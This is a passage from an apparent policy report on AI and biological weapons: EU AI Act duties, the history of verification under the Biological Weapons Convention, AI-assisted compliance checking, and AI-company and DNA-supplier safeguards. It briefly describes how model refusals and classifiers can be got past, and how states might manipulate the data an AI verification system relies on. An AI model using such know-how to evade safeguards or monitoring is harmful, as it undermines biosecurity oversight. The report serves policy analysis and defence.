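| Terrorist cell | Nothing that would stop it | The Terrorism Directive and national criminal law | Police and prosecutors |
| University | Probably nothing | National biosecurity and export laws | Its own government |
| AI company | The systemic-risk duties | National criminal law, if it knowingly helps | The AI Office |

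The Act's defence exclusion covers the military laboratory, even if it is in an EU country, but the laboratory breaks the Convention as soon as it begins to develop the weapon. It can run the downloaded model on its own computers, where neither the university nor the AI Office can see what it does. If it also used the company's chatbot, the company would still have its duties under the Act and could close the account, but this would only make the state's work less convenient.

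The cell commits a crime by seeking the weapon for a terrorist purpose, whether or not the chatbot answers. The AI Office has no power over the cell, and Article 55 does not require the company to report a suspicious user to the police.

The university's position is the least certain. The exclusion for research before market release ends when a model goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. But the Act counts a release as going on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity, which a free release by a university may not be. In the guidelines, the Commission raised its computing threshold partly to avoid treating academic research models as typical of what the Act should cover. If the university licensed the model to drug companies, the release would look commercial, and the AI Office would have to decide whether a model that writes only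 DNA is general-purpose. A national government could act sooner by requiring an export licence, as the Dutch government did with the bird flu study, if its law covers model weights and it learns of the release in time.

The company is the only one of the four that the AI Office can deal with directly. After an attack, the Office would ask whether the company had foreseen this kind of misuse, tested for it properly and applied the safeguards that its own risk tiers required. The company might escape a fine if it had done all this, even if its chatbot had helped the cell, but it could be fined for skipping the tests even if the chatbot had refused every question.

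## Why compliance with the Convention is hard to verify

A state preparing biological weapons may have no stockpile for inspectors to measure until shortly before it uses them, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and chemical inspectors can count shells. Biological material can be grown from a small amount, the equipment is the same as a vaccine maker would buy, and laboratory tests can't reveal the purpose that makes the work illegal. Governments have tried since 1991 to add a verification system to the Convention, without success. AI makes the earliest stages of a weapons project harder to detect, though so far it does little to hide the laboratory work that has to follow.

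### What inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors measure the stocks and compare the results with those declarations. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its rough figure for one bomb, so it can judge how large a discrepancy would matter.

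The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the chemical weapons treaty. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and its inspectors checked the destruction of these stockpiles until the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. The inspectors also visit chemical plants that handle listed substances above set amounts.

A limit on quantity means little for a living organism because it can multiply. Negotiators pointed out in 1999 that microbes kept at or below a permitted quantity could exceed it "within a matter of hours" (Revill, 2024, *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*). With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. A state could therefore keep one lawful vial in a freezer, hold no stockpile, and still be able to grow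 a large amount later. Toxins are an exception because they are chemicals and do not multiply. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers them, and its lists include ricin and saxitoxin.

James Revill, who heads work on weapons of mass destruction at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also gives figures for the size of the three systems.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
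| What inspectors measure | Uranium and plutonium | Declared weapons and listed chemicals | Nothing, as there are no inspectors |
| Visits in a year | 2,975 (2022) | 241 (before the pandemic) | None |
| Yearly spending on verification | Over $166 million | Over $32 million | None, from a total budget of $2.1 million |

About 17,000 institutions published papers on biology in 2022. At the OPCW's pace, inspectors would need roughly 70 years to visit each one once. Most of these institutions never handle a dangerous pathogen, so a real system would cover far fewer. But someone would have to choose which sites to include, and a cheating state would use one that was not on the list.

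The sites can also be small. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) cites an estimate of nearly 60 maximum-containment laboratories planned, under construction or in operation around the world. Many covered less than 200 square metres, which is smaller than a tennis court. Disposable growing vessels now also let one production plant make many products and switch between them quickly, so an inspection shows only what the plant is making that week.

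Even finding a dangerous organism does little to establish whether a country has violated the Convention, because inspectors still have to judge what the organism is for. Three episodes from the last fifty years show how hard that judgment is.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and was one of its three depositary governments, but it then expanded its weapons programme. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height, the whole programme, including the military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its largest plants were meant to start mass production if war threatened and held no weapons in peacetime, so an inspector looking for a stockpile there would have found none.

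In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military compound, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation some American scientists found plausible. The cause remained in dispute until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. That year, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to work in the city. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. This evidence had existed since 1979, but nobody outside the country could collect it without the government's permission.

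Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. American and British officials pressed Moscow for access, and in January 1991 they visited four institutes. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, and they got evasive answers to simple questions. At one institute, staff mentioned work on smallpox, although theirs was not one of the two laboratories in the world permitted to keep the virus. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts maintained that it was defensive, and the visitors had seen nothing that could force the hosts to admit otherwise.

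Britain, Russia and the United States tried to make such visits routine. In September 1992 they agreed to open their non-military biological sites to each other, with military sites to follow. Western teams visited Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams made return visits. At a Pfizer plant in Indiana, the Russians learned that the US government had built the site during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The plant had since produced antibiotics, but the Russians treated its history as evidence that America had kept a weapons capability. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Outsiders have still not inspected Russia's main military biology institutes.

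The visits worked best when the inspectors already knew what to look for. Without Pasechnik's information, they might have mistaken an aerosol chamber in a public health institute for defensive equipment. But the Indiana visit shows that inspectors who arrive suspicious can find support for their suspicions in an ordinary factory.

### Iraq

The United Nations had far stronger powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent a special commission, UNSCOM, which could go anywhere, interview anyone and return as often as it liked. Economic sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied. No treaty is likely to give inspectors as much power, because Iraq accepted these terms after losing a war.

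Inspectors still needed four years to get an admission from Iraq. When they visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, in 1991, Iraq told them the plant was for animal feed. They doubted this but had no proof. By early 1995 UNSCOM had used trade records to establish that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which laboratories raise bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. In August Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished the next year.

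Revill and colleagues quote former inspectors who drew practical lessons from this. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack found that many tools used together are far more reliable than a few. Terence Taylor called an understanding of global trade "critical on the biological side". Iraq had to buy abroad what it could not make at home, and the sellers kept records that Iraq could not alter.

UNSCOM could never show that the programme was over. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in secret in 1991, but it had few documents to back this up. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no active programme but could not rule one out. The US government instead believed an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had fabricated an account of mobile weapons laboratories. After the invasion of 2003, an American-led search found no biological stockpile and concluded that Iraq had abandoned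 the programme years before.

One defector told the truth about the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, but another lied about Iraq's. Governments need such sources, and the main use of inspectors may be to check their claims.

### The expert study and the protocol

Iraq's programme had shown that the Convention had no means of detecting violations, and in 1991 its parties set up a group of government experts known as VEREX. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals and satellite images to auditing records and inspecting sites. It reported in September 1993 that combinations of measures would strengthen the Convention, but that some of the technology was not yet good enough. For instance, ground sensors could not reliably identify an agent from a distance.

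The parties then negotiated over a legally binding protocol in 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. They worked from a draft that marked every disputed phrase with square brackets, and the last version had more than a thousand pairs. In 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced it with his own compromise text. Under it, states would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, their high-containment laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and could have investigated a suspected breach.

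The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Its main public reason was that the protocol would not work, because a violator could leave a secret site off its declaration, while visits to honest laboratories would find nothing and might create false confidence. Revill and colleagues report that the government also wanted to protect secret information about its biodefence work, and that drug and biotechnology companies feared inspectors would take commercial secrets. The chemical industry had accepted inspections a few years earlier. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector, thought it did so partly out of "historical guilt" about its part in chemical warfare, which the biotechnology companies did not share.

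Western allies expressed disappointment, and several non-aligned governments were much harsher. The best reply to the American argument is that no verification system catches every cheat. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) aims more modestly for a mechanism that is inexpensive to run and makes violations riskier by adding a chance of detection. A state that cheats while filing annual declarations must keep its lies consistent, and it must keep any secret site out of its official paperwork as well as hidden from satellites.

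That September, The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects. In one of them, a Pentagon agency had bought ordinary equipment on the open market and built a small plant in the Nevada desert, where it made harmless bacteria to find out whether a hostile state or group could do the same unnoticed. Each side could find support in this project, which suggested both that small plants could escape attention, as Washington had argued, and that the United States had projects it did not want to declare.

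The United States was only partly to blame for the outcome. China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and others had objected to Tóth's text in May 2001 and wanted to return to the bracketed draft. Most Western delegations had already stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of "enhancing confidence" instead. Revill and two diplomats who took part in the negotiations, John Borrie and Richard Lennane, judge that the group was still some way from agreeing on a robust system when the talks collapsed. They also doubt that the 2001 text would have increased confidence much in the years that followed.

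### The Working Group since 2022

For two decades after that, the parties did not discuss verification within the treaty. That changed in 2022, when the review conference created a Working Group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The group was given 60 days of meetings over four years. Revill counted only seven of those days, up to the end of 2025, that were for compliance and verification, and he thought that was too few to produce a blueprint.

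In the early sessions, Russia, China and others indicated support for some form of routine industry inspection, while the United States doubted that it would be of much value. Many delegations had not yet decided what they wanted verification to do. In December 2024 the group failed to reach consensus on a package that included its two most advanced proposals, one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. It then missed its target of finishing its work by the end of 2025.

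An extra session in February 2026 went better. The delegates agreed that the review conference in 2027 should set up an open-ended working group, meaning one that every party can join, on compliance and verification. Two disputes remained over what it would discuss, which CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes:

- Some governments argue that verification works only if it is legally binding, and would not spend time on anything less. Others would combine binding rules with voluntary measures.
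- The United States wanted the group to look only at Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some would include Article X, so that a refusal to share technology could also count as a failure to comply.

The dispute over Article X explains much of the slow pace. A government that wants easier access to biotechnology has little reason to accept inspections without something in return, and exporting countries do not want an international body to question their licensing decisions.

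By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had also settled almost all the wording on what the new verification group would discuss. The percentage overstates their progress, because each agreed passage is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. The chair had taken the hardest questions out of the main debate, including when decisions need consensus and whether the annual meeting of the parties may make them. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also had objections, including to the phrase "legally binding".

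Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better. One option is the Geneva Protocol, which could support investigations of attacks but would not cover a programme that had not yet used its weapons.

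The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could adopt the report and act on it "without delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The outcome was not yet known on the opening day. The parties' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, was to set the dates for the review conference.

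### What the 2027 conference could decide

If the report survives, the review conference will consider four main proposals: a scientific mechanism, a cooperation mechanism, a larger Implementation Support Unit and a new group on compliance and verification. The scientific mechanism would have a reporting committee of up to 25 experts and a larger review group that reports to the parties every year.

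The conference would only be starting another round of talks about verification, not sending out inspectors, and the last such round failed after more than six years. Even if the talks go well, inspections under the Convention are unlikely before the 2030s. The chair has also warned that some measures might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, unless the group finds a way for the 2027 conference to put them into effect at once.

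If the report fails, the parties will still hold their conference, but many may refuse to pay for another four years of meetings. Losing the scientific mechanism would matter particularly for AI, because that body could advise governments on which computing activities are relevant to compliance. Any future inspectors would need to know this before deciding what to ask for.

### What AI moves out of sight

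A weapon project used to need scientists in a laboratory from the beginning, but part of the planning and design can now be done on a computer in any building in any country. Revill and colleagues describe two related changes that began before today's AI models. Scientists can send a DNA sequence as a file and have a company make the molecule, which gets around export controls designed for vials and machines. Customers can also use "cloud labs", automated laboratories directed over the internet, to plan an experiment in one place and have it carried out in another.

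What outsiders could notice differs greatly from one activity to the next.

| Activity | What outsiders could notice | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model | The data centre, its chips and its electricity use | What the model can do in biology |
| Training a small biological model | Almost nothing | That the model exists |
| Asking a commercial chatbot | Nothing, unless the company reports it | What the answer was for |
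| Running a downloaded model | Nothing | That anyone is using it |
| Buying equipment and materials | Trade, customs and payment records | Whether the use is peaceful |
| Testing or producing an agent | Buildings, staff, waste and biological traces | Whether the purpose is defensive |
| Employing scientists | Careers, travel and publications, or gaps in them | What they do at work |

Looking for large computing facilities is a poor way to detect weapons work. Training a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would occupy around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading type from 2023, for about a month. A facility of that size is hard to hide, but a general-purpose model of that scale has many lawful uses. A single server with eight of the same chips could take the smallest version of the protein model ESM3 through its training data once in less than a month, and it would fit in a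 room that satellite images would not reveal. A state could also skip this training by downloading a finished model.

The company that runs a commercial chatbot can see users' queries, and it may keep records of them and may investigate, as Anthropic did in its five biology cases. Inspectors cannot see the queries, and an international inspectorate would have access to the company's records only if a government ordered the company to hand them over or the company volunteered them. A downloaded model leaves records only on the user's machines, where the user can delete them.

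AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a weapons project. If weapons work speeds up as research did in Anthropic's exercise with version 5.2, a small, carefully chosen team could replace a large design department. This would make verification harder, because insiders did so much to expose the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and a smaller team has fewer potential defectors. AI would mostly reduce the staff needed for desk work, though, and a state that wanted to produce a weapon in quantity would still need technicians, engineers and guards.

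A state might also hold no weapons but keep designs for them on a drive, along with an ordinary vaccine plant that could switch to weapons production in a crisis. Inspectors visiting the plant would find only vaccine production. The idea predates AI, since the Soviet reserve plants followed it too, but stored designs would make it cheaper.

A state that relied on untested AI designs would be taking a gamble, because today's design tools predict poorly how a virus will behave in people. A military that wanted to rely on a new agent would have to test it, which requires special rooms, experienced staff and usually animals. Aerosol chambers were among the things that alarmed visitors to the Soviet institutes in 1991. As long as the models are this unreliable, inspectors have the best chance of detecting a weapons programme at the testing stage. A state that uses AI only to work faster on a well-known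 agent would need fewer tests and might be harder to detect.

### Is verification more feasible than in 2001?

Revill and colleagues review VEREX's measures and think the technical case for verification has improved a great deal since then. In the early 1990s, commercial satellites could make out objects of 5 to 10 metres; today they can show details of 30 centimetres. Online databases let an analyst follow a country's publications, laws and trade in an afternoon. Drones can photograph a site before a team enters it. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, can reveal an organism that inspectors did not know to look for, whereas older tests detect only what they were designed to detect. Investigators can also use videos and social media posts, as the OPCW did in Syria.

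The argument relies on combining evidence from several tools. An unexplained building means little by itself, but it means more if the same institute has imported unusual equipment and its best-known virologists have stopped publishing. AI could help analysts find such combinations in large amounts of data.

Sequencing and trade data are the strongest items on the list because each addresses a weakness in earlier inspections. UNSCOM spent years piecing together Iraq's imports, and digital customs records could shorten that work considerably. Sequencing would have made it harder for Iraq to pass off Al Hakam as a feed factory, provided inspectors could take samples and the plant had not been thoroughly cleaned. The other tools help less with the central problem. Satellites show buildings but not the work inside them, and the Soviet institutes were never hard to find. Publication analysis is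 limited because secret programmes do not publish their results, and countries with few scientific publications give analysts little to compare.

Some of the progress also makes inspectors' work harder. DNA synthesis became cheaper along with sequencing, and better production equipment is also smaller and easier to reconfigure. Åke Sellström, who led UN chemical weapons inspectors in Syria, warns in a passage that Revill and colleagues cite that a small "garage"-type programme would be quite hard to detect. Verification has therefore improved most since 2001 for programmes like the Soviet Union's, with big plants and thousands of staff, and least for a team that works mainly on computers. A government starting a programme today would have reason to keep it small, although it would give up scale and reliability.

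Revill and colleagues acknowledge that modern techniques are of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking them, and that governments may suspect each other of manipulating the data for political ends. They want the parties to approve methods in advance, after laboratory tests and field exercises. Revill suggests a second VEREX to assess the new technology, and trial inspections by a group of willing countries from different regions. Trial inspections helped negotiators design the chemical weapons treaty's verification system. New trials would provide recent evidence on whether visits work, which has been disputed for thirty years, and no country outside the group could veto them.

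The parties do not have to copy the chemical weapons treaty. Revill (2024) argues in *Possible Models of BWC Verification* that other designs could cost less and still raise confidence in compliance. For biology, it would make sense to put less effort into routine visits to thousands of laboratories and more into analysing open data and sending a team quickly when several signs point to the same site.

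Revill argues that states should gain more from being inside a verification system than from staying out of it. This is a lower bar than guaranteed detection of every biological weapon, which he does not claim any affordable system could achieve. One gain would be a way to answer false accusations. When Russia accused Ukraine and the United States in 2022 of running weapons laboratories, the accused governments could not invite inspectors whose findings both sides had agreed in advance to respect. A verification system might have sent inspectors to those laboratories within days and published what they saw, even if it could not have found a hidden design team.

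## Using AI to check compliance

AI could help governments decide which laboratories to ask about, but it could not prove that a state has broken the Convention. In September 2025 the United States proposed an AI verification system for the Convention, and its officials gave little detail when they presented the idea in Geneva that December. Because violations are rare, most of the sites flagged by even an accurate system would be innocent, so an accusation based on a flag alone would usually be false.

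### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. The announcement still surprised diplomats, because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since.

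Neither the White House nor the State Department released a document explaining the plan. American diplomats briefed several governments before the Working Group met that December, but the US delegation did not submit a working paper. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event at the UN in Geneva. The official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as the main speaker. The planned discussion was to start with the question "What exactly is AI?" and cover how AI could help combat biological weapons.

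According to The Trench's account of the speech, DiNanno said AI could help states prepare their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate an attack, and screen DNA orders. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification at the end but did not mention AI. Officials from three other departments then described uses such as developing drugs and tracking pandemics. They sidestepped questions about how to ensure that AI-assisted verification worked.

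CBW Events (2025) also noted that many aspects were unresolved, but saw DiNanno's presence as a sign of political attention. The blog's author, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, could recall only three earlier appearances by a US secretary or under secretary of state.

There was little public sign of the plan at the treaty's meetings in 2026. CBW Events describes American positions on the scope of verification at the February and August sessions, but doesn't mention an AI system. When the August session opened, the only working paper submitted was from Iran. Trump addressed the General Assembly again that September, and The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) lists AI, but not biological weapons, among his main subjects. Two days later NTI, which had welcomed the original proposal, wrote of a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons. Work inside the US government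 or private talks with allies could have continued without appearing in these accounts.

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the treaty's parties to spend less time analysing the proposal and more time using the political opening. They can still do this without an American design, because other governments could propose their own.

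### From data to a question

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a plausible system for checking compliance. Without anyone entering a laboratory, the system could gather each country's yearly declarations and public information about it, look for gaps and unusual changes, and pass them to human analysts.

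Declarations arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text, in several languages. As a first step, a language model can turn them into tables for analysts to compare from year to year. An anomaly detector would then learn what is normal for a site or country and flag departures from it. The table gives examples of what it might find.

| Source | Change that the system might flag | Possible innocent explanation |
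|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | A laboratory disappears from the list | It closed, or a new official filled in the form |
| Scientific publications | An active institute suddenly stops publishing | Its grant ended |
| Trade and procurement records | Purchases for work with dangerous pathogens rise sharply | The country is fighting an outbreak |
| Satellite images | A secure new building appears | It is a vaccine plant |
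| Disease reports | An unusual illness appears near a laboratory | The outbreak is natural |

An analyst would check each flag against other evidence. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that the government concerned should then receive a notice explaining the flag and have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, other parties could ask for consultations under Article V of the Convention.

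People have to tell the system which changes matter. UNIDIR (2026) reports that VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in treaty verification, and King's College London have used a method from nuclear inspectors to identify these changes. They mapped the routes an imaginary weapons programme could take from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, and listed what outsiders could observe along the way. They then compared the list with what states already declare and found gaps in the declarations.

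Two universities in Hamburg are testing a different use of AI, inside factories. Their VERIBIO project trains a model on the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. If the fingerprint changes, someone may have replaced the strain with one that makes something harmful. The method could help monitor plants that switch quickly between products, and is meant to do so without revealing the company's process. The research is at an early stage, and a plant would have to agree to the monitoring.

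### What SIPRI found in use

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines less ambitious uses of AI as well as distributed ledgers, which are shared records that reveal any later change to an entry. Blockchains are the best-known kind.

| Task | In use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
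| Laboratory oversight | AI that spots irregularities in drug manufacturing, and AI features in laboratory software | AI to help regulators target inspections, and ledgers of sample transfers |
| Classifying exports | AI assistants in a few governments and companies | Models trained on a country's past licensing decisions |
| Choosing the right export licence | No example given | AI that picks out simple cases |
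| Checking who will use an export | Prototype ledgers for chemical and nuclear records | A ledger of end-user certificates for biological goods |
| Yearly declarations | Nothing | AI that compares and drafts reports, and ledgers that preserve each version |
| Judging compliance | Nothing | AI analysis of public data |

Laboratory software already records who entered, which samples they took and what materials they used. An AI model could detect when someone withdraws samples unusually often or uses materials that do not fit the approved experiment. This would help a regulator between inspections and could expose a dishonest employee. It would do little against a state programme, because the government that runs the weapons laboratory also controls the regulator.

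Export control is further along in using AI. A South Korean institute uses AI for the initial classification of large quantities of nuclear goods. Australia's defence department has a public chatbot that answers questions about export law and warns users that it may be wrong. Smith and colleagues report that ordinary chatbots often misclassify products when given only the law and a technical description, because the rules contain many layers of conditions and exceptions. Their evidence dates from early 2026, so newer models may do better. Some companies use safer software that asks an engineer a series of questions and refers difficult cases to a specialist.

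Ledgers have a mixed record. IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed TradeLens, their ledger for world trade, because too few companies joined. A ledger of end-user certificates would have the same problem, since exporters, customers and several governments would all need to join. It also would not stop someone from submitting a false certificate, although it would make the certificate easier to trace.

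Countries may need the most help with their declarations. Since 2020, 60 of the 189 parties have filed one every year, 76 have filed in some years and 53 have not filed. By mid-2025, 35 had not filed since the system began in 1987. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to overstretched officials, and less to political resistance. In many countries one person has to collect the information from the ministries of health, science, agriculture and defence, and a successor may have to start again. A tool that found last year's answers and flagged contradictions could save that person weeks.

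### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Violations are probably rare among the world's biological sites, so any flag raised by an AI system is only limited evidence of a violation. The figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a system monitors 2,000 sites, of which 4 are violating the Convention. It flags 90% of the violating sites and 5% of the compliant ones. On average, it will flag 3.6 of the 4 violating sites and about 100 of the 1,996 compliant sites. A flagged site therefore has roughly a 3.5% chance of being in violation (3.6 out of about 103.4). A government that accused every flagged site would make about 28 false accusations for each true one.

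The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a site is a violator from 0.2% to 3.5% and leaves inspectors with 103 sites to consider instead of 2,000. But the system would have to flag fewer than 1 in 550 compliant sites for a flagged site to be more likely a violator than not.

Further checks can separate violators from honest sites more reliably than the flag alone. In a hypothetical process, analysts examine every flagged site using new evidence, and inspectors then visit those that still look suspicious. Each step in this example keeps 90% of the violators and clears 90% of the honest sites.

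| Stage | Violators remaining | Honest sites remaining | Chance that a remaining site is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 4 | 1,996 | 0.2% |
| After the AI flag | 3.6 | 99.8 | 3.5% |
| After the analysts' review | 3.2 | 10.0 | 25% |
| After a visit | 2.9 | 1.0 | 75% |

Inspectors would have to make about 13 visits, which is few by the standards of chemical weapons inspections. But most of those visits would be to honest sites, so a visit could not be treated as an accusation. Inspectors could add some sites at random so that outsiders could not tell which ones the system had flagged. Even after all three steps, one site in four would be innocent, and on average about one of the four violators would have escaped detection.

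The improvement at each step depends on new evidence. If the analysts only reread the data that produced the flag, they will probably repeat the original mistakes. A visit may also clear fewer honest sites than the example assumes, because inspectors can find a dangerous organism and still not know what it is for.

If the system ran every year and each year's errors were independent, about 40% of honest sites would be wrongly flagged at least once within ten years. A country with 300 honest sites would have to explain about 15 wrongly flagged sites each year.

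Nobody knows what share of violators an AI system would catch, because measuring this would require testing it on many known violators, and there are only a few well-documented biological weapons programmes. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes predate most of the online data that a modern system would use. A developer could train a model to recognise those programmes and still not know whether it would detect a small team designing agents on computers.

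### Objections from governments

A flag from an AI system would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. The parties also have no agreed way to examine the system's reasoning, contest it or act on it. Smith and colleagues warn that AI could therefore deepen disagreements about compliance.

The data are also uneven. According to Implementation Support Unit figures cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 parties submitted declarations but 74 of them restricted access, leaving public declarations from only 39, about a fifth of all parties. A system that relied on public data would have more data on countries that publish freely than on secretive states with few scientific journals, so it might flag the open countries more often. If they faced more questions as a result, they would have a reason to publish less.

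Many governments would distrust a system that the United States built and ran. Trump announced the system in the same passage where he blamed foreign laboratories for the pandemic, and a rival could easily suspect Washington of choosing data or settings to support its accusations. Washington would likewise distrust a Chinese system. An international body could run the system instead, or several governments could each run a copy and compare results. Whoever ran it would have to explain each flag, since governments are unlikely to accept a software finding they cannot question.

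Explaining how the system works can help violators learn what triggers a flag and try to avoid it. States could also plant false information in the public sources on which the system relies. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends regularly testing the system against deliberate manipulation. It also recommends publishing summaries of the results without the code or models. Withholding the code and models would make the system harder to cheat, but also harder for a suspicious government to trust. A reasonable compromise would be to let experts from several rival states inspect the code in confidence.

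Companies also have reasons to object to sharing data. Purchase records and production details can reveal what a firm is developing, and even the date and size of a sample transfer may be sensitive. Some techniques can compare encrypted data without revealing it, but the treaty's parties have no common rules on what to share and what to protect. Without commercial data, the system would lose some of the evidence that is hardest for a government to fake, such as the trade records that helped expose Iraq's programme.

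### Building trust without proof

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still argue that better analysis would build trust. A government that answers a clear question in a way others can check removes one reason for suspicion, even though it has not proved that it has no weapons. More complete declarations would also reduce misunderstandings. NTI supports using AI as part of a broader strategy that includes better declarations, outside assessments of countries' compliance, and a stronger Implementation Support Unit. It is also working on its own pilot to find signs of high-risk or illicit activity.

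Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial using only declarations and public data. Participating states would fill in slightly revised forms that computers can read more easily, and poorer countries could receive translation help and small grants. If the 2027 review conference creates the new working group on verification, that group could run the trial. This is a sensible way to begin because it needs no right of inspection and a state that dislikes the results can leave.

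However, a program that finds contradictions in a draft declaration would also help a dishonest government keep its story consistent, which weakens the argument for trust. Other governments should therefore give less weight to whether a declaration is internally consistent and more to whether it matches evidence the declaring state does not control, such as another country's export records.

The proposed trial would measure how complete the declarations were, how many states took part, whether their questions were resolved and whether they found the process fair. These are good measures of trust, but they would not show whether the system can find a hidden programme. A participating government could test that by setting up a harmless imitation of one, as the Pentagon did in Nevada, without telling the analysts where it was. One such test could not establish a detection rate, but if the imitation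 went undetected, governments would know not to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

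## What AI companies and DNA suppliers can block

AI companies and DNA suppliers can stop a weapon project by withholding something it needs, without having to prove what the project is for. This works best against individuals and small groups, who get most of what they need from others. A government with its own models, DNA synthesisers and laboratories can avoid nearly all of these checks.

### Why a refusal needs less proof than an accusation

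DNA suppliers can act on fairly weak evidence, as long as honest customers can quickly get a mistaken refusal reversed. A supplier can turn down an order simply because the customer will not explain it, and a mistake delays an honest scientist by only a few days. Inspectors rarely find the evidence of hostile purpose that governments need to show that a state has broken the Convention, and a false accusation between states can start a diplomatic crisis.

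The checks have to be placed at points that most projects pass through. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate subjects under prevention. Governments can add export licences and rules based on how much computing went into a model.

| Check | Who checks | What they see | What they can refuse | Main weakness |
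|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | The company running it | Requests, answers and account details | An answer or an account | Models that run on the user's own computer |
| DNA synthesis | The supplier or the maker of the machine | The sequence and the customer | An order or a print job | Suppliers that do not screen |
| Export licence | A national authority | The item, the buyer and the stated use | The export | Published software and purchases at home |
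| Compute threshold | A regulator | The computing used in training | Release without tests or safeguards, if the law allows | Small models |

### Safeguards on models that companies run themselves

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can use several safeguards to stop users from getting dangerous answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups them by function. Some limit the dangerous information in the model, usually because the developer removed it from the training data. Others make the model refuse certain requests.

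Classifiers separately check requests and answers, so a user who gets the model to comply still has to get past them. Staff can also review an account's activity over weeks, because questions that seem harmless one at a time may add up to a worrying project.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that dual use makes all of this difficult. A strict classifier will block some vaccine researchers, but loosening it will let some weapons scientists through. Strictness can also harm security. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes how expert teams could use AI to spot threats earlier and develop countermeasures, and those teams ask many of the questions that a strict classifier blocks.

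### How reliable the safeguards are

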